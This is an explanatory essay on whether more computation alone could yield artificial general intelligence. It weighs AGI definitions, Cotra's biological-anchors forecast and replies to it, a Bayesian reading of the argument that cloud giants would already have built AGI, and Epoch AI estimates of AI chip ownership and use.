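# Could brute-force computation alone produce artificial general intelligence?

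## What "brute force", "alone" and "general intelligence" mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Since about 2010, developers have trained AI systems with rapidly growing amounts of computation, and the systems have become far more capable. Forecasters disagree about whether existing methods will reach AGI given more computation and data, or whether AGI needs fundamentally new methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

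"Computation is enough for AGI" can describe at least three different projects, with different prospects, and whether anyone has built AGI depends on which published definition one picks. Both ambiguities affect a common-sense argument that computation is not enough. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the giant data-centre companies or "hyperscalers", own most of the world's AI chips, so they would have built AGI by now if computation were enough, and they have not. The logic is valid, but whether the premises are true depends on what the terms mean.

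### Compute and training

In AI, "compute" means the calculation used or available for training and running systems. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, close to Nvidia's rating for its H100 chip, but achieves only 40% of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The total is

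10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A million of the same chips would need longer than the one day you get by dividing this work evenly among them, because training is a long sequence of steps and each step needs the result of the one before. Quantities in this field vary so widely that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP is an increase of two orders of magnitude.

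Chips supply only the arithmetic. A training run also needs a recipe, data and people. The recipe specifies the neural network's design and size, and the rule for adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine what the network does). People choose the recipe, test changes to it in small experiments, clean the data, decide what counts as good behaviour and step in when the run goes wrong.

Most of today's leading models go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. It repeats this across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts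 more likely.

Running the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. A user can apply more of it to a hard question by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. A company with spare chips can therefore use them in several ways, and there is no reason to expect each to improve results equally.

### Three projects that people call brute force

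In its most literal sense, brute force means blind search. A company would generate candidate programs or network designs without knowing which were promising, run each one, and keep any that passed a test of general intelligence.

In theory, something like this could work with unlimited compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes an idealized mathematical agent called AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start, revises the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but some algorithms approximate it and get better with more compute. Very little human insight goes into these algorithms beyond the definition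 of AIXI.

According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions of these algorithms need very rapidly growing compute to improve only linearly. More generally, they write that giving naive search more compute fails in virtually all domains beyond toy problems. They count chess among these domains, though many people think of it as the great success of brute force. Capability gains have come from searching more efficiently, for instance by using rules of thumb to cut down the options, or by using a learned estimate of how good a position is instead of playing it out.

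AI companies do something closer to scaling a known method, applying it to larger models with more data and more compute. Training can also be described as a search through the possible settings of a network's parameters, but the search is heavily guided. At every step the algorithm calculates which small adjustment would reduce the error, so it only has to examine a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Evidence that blind search is hopeless therefore has little bearing on scaling.

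Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", who think that scaling and AI-assisted research could produce AGI by around 2030, with better algorithms helping a little. They contrast them with "paradigm shift advocates", who think AGI will build on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) but needs significant further ideas. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. There are two disputes here, one about whether scaling will keep delivering improvements and the other about whether those improvements add up to general intelligence. A long record of smooth progress is mostly evidence about the first.

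Finally, a company could spend its compute on AI systems that look for better methods. These systems would propose changes to the training recipe, write the code, run the experiments and keep what worked, so the recipe would improve without human researchers working on it. Genewein and colleagues treat this kind of "recursive improvement" as a separate pathway from scaling. They are discussing progress beyond AGI, but the distinction applies just as well before it. They also point out that there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast, so capabilities could explode, taper off quickly, or do anything in between.

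### What "alone" holds fixed

The word "alone" means something different in each project.

| Project | Method | Data | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | Unknown at the start; the search must find it | Whatever the test environment contains | The search procedure and the test |
| Scaling a known method | Fixed at the existing recipe | Grows with the model or, on a stricter reading, stays fixed | Those already in the recipe |
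| AI systems doing research | Free to change | AI systems can gather or generate more | Those behind the first AI researchers; machines supply the rest |

Compute depends on some human contribution in all of these rows. Even for a blind search, someone has to write a test for general intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one.

Forecasts often use a quantity called "effective compute", which combines compute with ideas. Genewein and colleagues calculate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms that reach the same performance with less calculation. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The factor of 3 comes from researchers' ideas, and without it compute grows by a factor of 3.75 a year. Over a decade that compounds to about 550,000, compared with 10 billion for effective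 compute. Extrapolating effective compute therefore assumes a steady supply of new methods. "Scaling a known method" rules these out, and under "AI systems doing research" the AI systems would have to provide them.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about finding AGI or running it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes an influential idea called the "compute overhang", which holds that the right algorithms, once invented, could run almost at once on chips that data centres already have. The essay is sceptical about how much can be concluded from the idea. But if it is right, the world could have enough chips to run an AGI before anyone knows what program to put on them. So even if compute alone is not enough to produce AGI, the missing ingredient may be the algorithms rather than more compute.

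### Which definition of AGI

The argument about cloud companies also assumes that AGI does not exist yet. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only equalled people at most jobs would not meet this definition, nor would one that needed constant supervision.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold, based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "Emerging AGI" performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent AGI" reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, where "skilled" means that, for example, only people fluent in English count for a test of English writing.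 In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging and listed Competent as not yet achieved.

Other people's definitions of AGI fall far apart on the ladder. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGIs because they could do such a wide range of things. Morris and colleagues place that standard at Emerging and OpenAI's definition three rungs higher, at Exceptional. They think Competent best matches most of the definitions in between.

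*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its definition on the tests psychologists use on people. It requires an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and visual processing, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Because AGI requires 100%, a system with perfect marks on the other nine abilities would score 90% and not qualify, however much useful work it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, saying that they are measuring human-level AI and not predicting automation.

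The meaning of "human level" also depends on which humans AI systems are compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That group is probably easier to beat at many tasks than the skilled adults used in the levels framework.

Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only one based purely on task performance supported the claim. The levels framework, the psychological tests and definitions based on learning new skills did not, and the economic definition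 was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so this is more of a worked example than a measurement. The wording of survey questions has a similarly large effect. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116.

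The same confusion surrounded the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Bauschard (2026) judged in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence did not show Astra meeting the charter's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

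So the premise that nobody has AGI is false at the Emerging level, which chatbots reached years ago. It is open to serious dispute at the Competent level, and it looks true by the definition in OpenAI's charter, at least for systems the public knows about. An AGI would probably exist inside a company before anyone outside could test it. OpenAI's recent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for instance, came from an internal model more capable than Astra.

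In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple queries. If intelligence requires this kind of efficiency, and the resources used in training count, then a system produced by brute force fails almost by definition.

The answer changes if only the finished system's efficiency counts. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. According to the AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. But the result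 shows that a model can be expensive to train and still learn efficiently afterwards.

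## The argument that cloud providers would already have succeeded

Written out in full, the argument about the cloud companies has three premises:

1. If compute alone were enough to produce AGI, a company with enough compute would have produced it by now.
2. The hyperscalers have enough compute.
3. Nobody has produced AGI.

The conclusion is that compute alone is not enough. The second premise, that cloud providers have enough compute, depends on the method. A company can own plenty of chips for one method and only a billionth of what another needs, so nobody can judge the argument without an estimate of how much compute AGI would take. The first premise, that providers would have built AGI if they could, is weaker, since companies don't do many of the things they could.

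### The lifetime anchor

The most careful published version of the argument starts from such an estimate. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI model. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra described this as a single trained model which, with copies running everywhere, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a model might fall short of full AGI. The 2020 report pictures it raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

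Nobody could measure the requirement directly, so Cotra used several quantities from biology as reference points, or "anchors". For each one she asked how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020, allowing researchers a few years to find a suitable design. The "lifetime anchor" is the amount of computation that a human brain does while growing up. She took the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s and a person to need about a billion seconds, or a little over 30 years, to reach peak productivity:

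10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the computer game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, at a cost of around $1 million. At the same price per FLOP, a human lifetime of computation would have cost only about $10 million.

Cotra did not expect a machine to learn as efficiently as a child, so she multiplied the figure by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000, which gives a median of about 10^27 FLOP. One reason was that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. She also compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Babies may also start life with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a machine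 would have to acquire. She admitted that the factor was somewhat arbitrary, and she spread her probability over many orders of magnitude around it.

Even with this adjustment, the lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that a training run no bigger than AlphaStar's would have produced a transformative model, and a large chance that a run costing $30 million to $1 billion would have. Many companies could have afforded such a run, but none had produced a transformative model. Cotra considered this a major point against the anchor.

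She turned the point into a rule that gave requirements below 10^23 FLOP roughly zero probability, because AlphaStar had already used that much. Requirements above 10^27 FLOP kept all their probability. Between the two, the penalty shrank steadily, so a requirement of 10^25 FLOP would lose about half. The upper cut-off looks reasonable. At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion, ten thousand times as much as AlphaStar. The absence of such a run is therefore very little evidence about whether it would have worked.

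The rule removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. Cotra described this as almost a factor of two, though a cut of 30% is closer to a factor of 1.4. She gave the anchor a weight of 5% in her overall forecast.

Most of her scepticism came not from the argument about rich companies but from how badly the anchor fitted with what she knew about training neural networks. For the anchor to be right, either a model much smaller than the brain would have to be enough and learn from very short tasks, or a large model would have to need far less data than existing trends suggested. She had already marked the anchor down for this reason. If the absence of a transformative model then led her to cut its probability by 30% to reach 5%, she would otherwise have given it about 7%, and a full factor of two implies 10%. The absence of such a model therefore lowered her estimate by somewhere between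 two and five percentage points.

Cotra also made a broader version of the argument, which does not depend on anyone having completed the decisive run. If transformative AI were imminent, the yearly value added by AI would have to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions in a very short time. If the lifetime anchor were right, she would have expected AI to be earning much more in 2020, and investors to be paying much more for it, even though she did not think that markets are always efficient or that technology always advances smoothly.

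### An algorithm that nobody has discovered

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, replied that people cannot use an algorithm that does not exist yet. He supposed that human intelligence comes from a particular learning algorithm, fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that researchers do not understand now but will one day. In that case, rich companies would have had nothing to show in 2020, however cheap the final training run was going to be. Byrnes did not fully believe these assumptions, and he acknowledged that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected them.

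Byrnes thought there was a more than about 25% chance that it could cost under $10 million. He objected to the factor of 1,000 because he thought it counted the same handicap twice. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of the computation chips would need to match a brain, so it already includes the inefficiency of doing the brain's work on silicon. For example, a chip-based simulation running at 10^15 FLOP/s might draw 200 kilowatts, which is already 10,000 times the roughly 20 watts a real brain uses. He therefore saw no reason to multiply by another 1,000 on the grounds that human artefacts are generally inefficient.

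If anything, he expected the factor to be well below 1 after programmers had spent a few years tidying up the algorithm. Some circuits of neurons, for example, only send a wave of activity round and round. Simulating 30 such neurons and all their connections takes a fair amount of arithmetic, but a programmer who knows what the circuit is for can replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

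This reply leaves open the possibility of cheap AGI, but it doesn't support the claim that compute alone is enough. In Byrnes's scenario, which is a case of the compute overhang, a company that bought ten times as many chips would still lack the necessary idea.

A believer in compute alone could answer that computers might find the algorithm themselves, through blind search or automated research. This is possible, but the relevant amount of computation would then be what the search requires, which can't be estimated from the computation a brain performs in a lifetime.

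### When the absence of AGI is evidence

The absence of AGI counts against a claim about compute only if, were the claim true, someone would probably have built AGI by now and the rest of us would know about it. For that to be so, four conditions must hold.

The argument requires that some company had enough computing capacity to produce AGI and was free to use it on one project for long enough. Chips rented to customers do not count. Whether this condition holds depends entirely on the estimate of how much computation AGI needs. Any hyperscaler can perform 10^24 FLOP, but none can perform the roughly 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor.

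The argument also requires that there was already a known method to run, which is true if the claim is about scaling an existing recipe but not if it is about an undiscovered algorithm. Even after an algorithm is discovered, a large run would take a while to set up, because people have to write the software, adapt the chips and learn how to use both. Byrnes guessed that this would take three to six years. Deep learning took about seven, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the billion-parameter language model GPT-2 in 2019.

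Then somebody must have tried. An example in Cotra's report shows how much this matters. She worked out what it would cost to train a small model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. On her usual assumptions about neural networks the answer was about $200 million, and she was not surprised that nobody had done it, because such a model would not be worth that much. On a different hypothesis, which ties the amount of training data to the size of the genome, the cost was only a little over $2 million. Researchers had made various attempts at this kind of learning, so on that hypothesis their lack of success was substantial evidence that something was wrong. The same missing model was strong evidence in one case and hardly any in the other. (GPT-6 Astra now does something much like this on ARC-AGI-3, so what was missing in 2020 was not impossible.)

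Finally, other people must be able to see the success. Cotra's definition almost guarantees this, since nobody could hide a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. If AGI is defined by its abilities instead, a company could more easily keep it secret.

Bayes' rule shows how much these conditions matter. Let p be the probability you give to the claim that compute is enough, before considering whether anyone has succeeded. Let s be the probability that you would have seen a success by now if the claim were true. Assume that if the claim is false there is no success to see. After observing no success, your probability should be

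p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If p = 0.5 and success would almost certainly have shown (s = 0.9), the result is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. That is close to a refutation, and roughly what people have in mind when they make the argument about cloud companies.

Now suppose you think there is a 90% chance that some company had the capacity, a 50% chance that it also had the right method, a 50% chance that it then tried at the necessary scale, and a 60% chance that the rest of the world would then know. Multiplying these gives s = 0.135, so the same observation lowers your estimate only from 50% to 0.4325/0.9325, or about 46%.

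These inputs are all invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A few moderate doubts, multiplied together, leave the argument with almost no force. Cotra's rule fits the same formula. Removing 30% of an anchor's probability is equivalent to setting s to 0.3, which would lower a 50% credence to about 41%.

### Would the argument have ruled out GPT-3?

GPT-3, released in May 2020, could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. A few months earlier, someone could have argued that this was impossible because Google had more computing power than OpenAI and employed many of the world's best AI researchers. By this reasoning, if simply making a text predictor bigger had such an effect, Google would already have done it.

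The same argument, made before GPT-3, would have been wrong. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, reports that GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind had built earlier. The design of GPT-3 dated from early 2018, and the training run cost a few million dollars. Google therefore had the capacity, the money and a published method for about two years, but did not try to build such a model.

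Gwern attributed this to a lack of conviction. He thought DeepMind believed that researchers would have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, and that compute was mainly a tool for finding the right algorithms. He thought Google Brain, Google's other big AI group, was too interested in practical products to gamble on anything so speculative. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who also said that conviction was what was missing once the data and compute were available. Gwern was an outsider and an enthusiast for scaling, so his account of what people at Google believed deserves some caution, though the numbers alone are enough to support the main point.

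The argument is also somewhat self-defeating. If every company concludes that an idea is bad because no rival has tried it, no company will try it, and the lack of attempts will still look like evidence against it.

One objection is that companies would try much harder to build AGI than GPT-3, because GPT-3 was a curiosity and AGI would be the most valuable product in history. That is true if they can tell in advance which training run will lead to AGI, but in 2020 most of them evidently could not make that kind of prediction. The argument would have been wrong about GPT-3 for around two years, from when it became feasible until it was built. It is therefore unreliable for things that have only just become affordable, but more reliable for things that many companies have been able to afford for a decade.

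Belief in scaling is no longer rare, at least for large language models. In a 2020 essay, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, let alone start an arms race. Gwern also asked whether people would soon be casually discussing models 100 times larger. The reply to that question, added in October 2025, is "Roughly, yes."

### What larger runs have done to the argument

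Runs of 10^24 FLOP are now small. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2020. Starting from GPT-3 and continuing at that rate for six years gives

3.1 × 10^23 × 3.6^6 ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

This figure is an extrapolation and does not describe any particular model. But it is hundreds of times the brain's total lifetime computation, and close to the 10^27 FLOP at which Cotra stopped counting the absence of success as evidence.

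The test has gone further, because her requirements assume the methods of 2020. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, has grown about 10.7-fold a year. After six years at that rate, the largest runs are equivalent to roughly 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This figure is uncertain because it compounds an uncertain growth rate over six years, but even a large error would leave it above 10^27.

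No training run has produced a transformative model as the report defines it, since the world economy is not growing at 30% a year. If Cotra applied her rule again today, she would remove more than half of the lifetime anchor's probability instead of 30%, because the rule would exclude everything below the median. On this reading, she was right to lower the anchor's probability and could have lowered it further.

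Her broader argument about economic value now supports the opposite conclusion. In 2020 AI was much less useful than she would have expected if transformative AI were close. Since then, larger training runs and better methods have made AI systems useful for much longer and harder work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed about half the time at some programming tasks that take a person years. Those tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas, and the paper predicted 90% reliability only for tasks that take a person hours or days. Still, such abilities are the intermediate steps whose absence in 2020 counted against the lifetime anchor.

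A requirement somewhat above what anyone has tried would explain both why the models keep improving and why none has transformed the economy. Cotra put most of her probability on hypotheses other than the lifetime anchor, including 65% on ones that scale up neural networks to roughly the size of a brain, with median requirements between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. Nobody has reached even the bottom of that range, so the lack of success so far is very weak evidence against these hypotheses.

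Astral Codex Ten judged that the report's main mistake was to expect AGI too late. Its central forecast was around the 2050s, largely because it assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was closer to 200%. In 2022, Cotra moved her own forecast to 2040. A later version of her model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates. This is awkward for the claim about compute alone, because the biggest surprise was how much progress came from better methods.

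### Whether anyone has succeeded

People still disagree about the third premise, that nobody has produced AGI. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten assumed that AGI was still to come. A commenter there wrote that AI was already much smarter than humans in many ways, but that they could not imagine calling the systems of the day AGI. By September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman thought that AGI had arrived.

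Some people seem to hold both views at once. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a panel whose moderator had defined AGI as AI that can do everything the best human experts can. Other panellists expected this within five years, yet eight of the ten people on the panel also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked some of them how both could be true, they switched to a weaker definition, telling her that "we kind of already have AGI" and that people keep raising the standard.

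Anyone who agrees with Huang and Brockman has to give up the argument about cloud companies, because it depends on AGI not having been built yet. But it does not follow that compute alone was enough. OpenAI built Astra after researchers at many companies had spent years changing the methods, so even if Astra counts as a success, it does not show what more chips would have achieved without the new ideas.

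Those who deny that AGI exists have a different problem, because they must use the same definition in all three premises. Clearly, nobody has met Cotra's standard of transforming the economy. But a standard that high probably takes more compute to meet, and economies take time to change even after the right model exists, so there is less reason to expect anyone to have met it by now. A lower standard makes it more reasonable to expect success by now, but also harder to deny that it has happened.

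## Who holds the computing power and what they have built with it

The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, but they rent many of them to other companies and use many others to decide which posts and advertisements people see. Judging whether the companies trying to build AGI had enough compute therefore requires knowing how much of it they could use.

### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates of AI computing power come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. It counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on how many low-precision (8-bit) operations each chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as Nvidia's H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100e. The unit reflects a chip's theoretical peak speed but not its memory or its links to other chips, which can matter a great deal. According to Epoch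 AI's *AI chips*, a page of its latest findings, the world's AI chip capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by the 8-bit measure but 4.6-fold by a measure of how well the chips run AI agents.

No public register lists who owns how much computing power. Epoch AI uses chipmakers' reported revenue to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides these among the buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

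By this method, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google alone owned around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Most of Google's capacity was TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave probably owned much of the rest.

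The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total also grows about 2.6-fold during 2026, it will reach roughly 50 million H100e by the end of the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Some of those may be for Anthropic, which planned to buy a large number of TPUs that year.

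### Who uses them

A chip takes weeks or months to get from the factory into a working data centre. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much of this computing power five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

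| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the compute in operation if the delay is three months and about half if it is six months. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published a few months earlier, which put OpenAI's share of the world's working compute at 10% to 15% and the five developers' combined share at probably less than half.

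The evidence for the rows varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this, using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave almost the same answer, 1.64 million H100e. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo its rival OpenAI wrote for investors.

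The DeepMind figure involves more guesswork, which Epoch AI sets out in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% were running, or 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half, so its overall share is

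0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46.

3.4 million times 0.46 is about 1.6 million. Both guesses could easily be wrong, and DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

The rest of Google's capacity goes to outside cloud customers and to products such as search, maps and advertising. Meta has no cloud business, and roughly half of its AI compute goes to recommender systems, the models that choose what appears in people's feeds. These models are now large neural networks, and they support an advertising business with over $200 billion in annual revenue. Other chips run models from smaller developers, or systems for biology, robotics and generating images and video. Epoch AI could not say whether hyperscalers devote the most compute to cloud customers, their own AI labs or their other products.

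### Fleets and training runs

A developer's whole fleet is far larger than its biggest training run. Suppose each H100e performs 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision used in training, and achieves 40% of that in practice, as in the earlier example. If OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 did nothing but train one model for a year, the total would be

1.74 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

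The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. All of OpenAI's chips together could do that much arithmetic in just over eight days.

In practice, OpenAI could not use the whole fleet in this way. About half of its compute in 2025 went to serving its roughly one billion users, and the other half went to research and development. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The fleet also quadrupled during 2025, so most of it was not available at the start of the year. The chips are also spread over many sites, and a big training run is easier in one place. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a little over a million H100e.

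OpenAI's whole fleet of AI chips could perform 10^27 FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, in under three weeks. All the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025 would have needed about 50 years to perform 10^31 FLOP, the low end of her medians for scaled-up neural networks. Both requirements assume 2020 methods, and better methods have since lowered them.

### The tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had computing power equivalent to about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025.

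Some of the developers most determined to build AGI have been renting the cloud companies' chips for years, so the question of why those companies haven't used their chips to build AGI rests on a mistake. This makes it harder to explain the absence of AGI by saying that nobody has tried, at least by scaling up current methods. But only part of the cloud companies' compute has gone into the attempt, since Microsoft's and Amazon's other customers were using the chips for other things.

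In 2026 SpaceXAI, which had mainly used its chips itself, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic had spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. A company that thought more chips were all it needed to reach AGI would be unlikely to rent so many to a competitor. But SpaceXAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, so it may have wanted the money to build more.

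### Does more compute mean better models?

Having the most compute does not guarantee having the best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that the best publicly available model in December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A year earlier, Anthropic was using about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI and a quarter as much as Google owned. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding tasks that models carry out on their own, though DeepMind had probably had more compute than Anthropic.

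Anthropic's disadvantage may have shrunk by the time it trained Fable 5.2. Its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Causation may also run the other way, because companies with good models earn more money to spend on chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it used the money to sign large contracts for more capacity. Even a perfect correlation between compute and model quality would partly reflect successful companies buying more compute.

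Meta shows that a company can have plenty of chips and still fall behind. In 2024 it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, with about twice the compute used to train GPT-4. Raschka calculated that when the model came out, it was 71 days behind the best closed model. Meta then expanded its fleet rapidly, and at the end of 2025 it owned more compute than OpenAI rented. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

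Amazon is another hyperscaler whose model is weaker than its tenant's. On December 1, 2026, it released Ergo, an "open-weight" model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first two tests in this table use private tasks that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data, and the other two are public.

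| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (software engineering, private) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks, private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering, public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (science, public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi outscored Anthropic on DeepSWE, but on very long tasks Anthropic's Opus 5.5 succeeded about three times as often as Ergo and more than four times as often as Kimi. So estimates of how far one company is behind another depend heavily on the choice of test. On the private software tasks, Ergo beat the previous generation of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 (which scored 55.3) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8).

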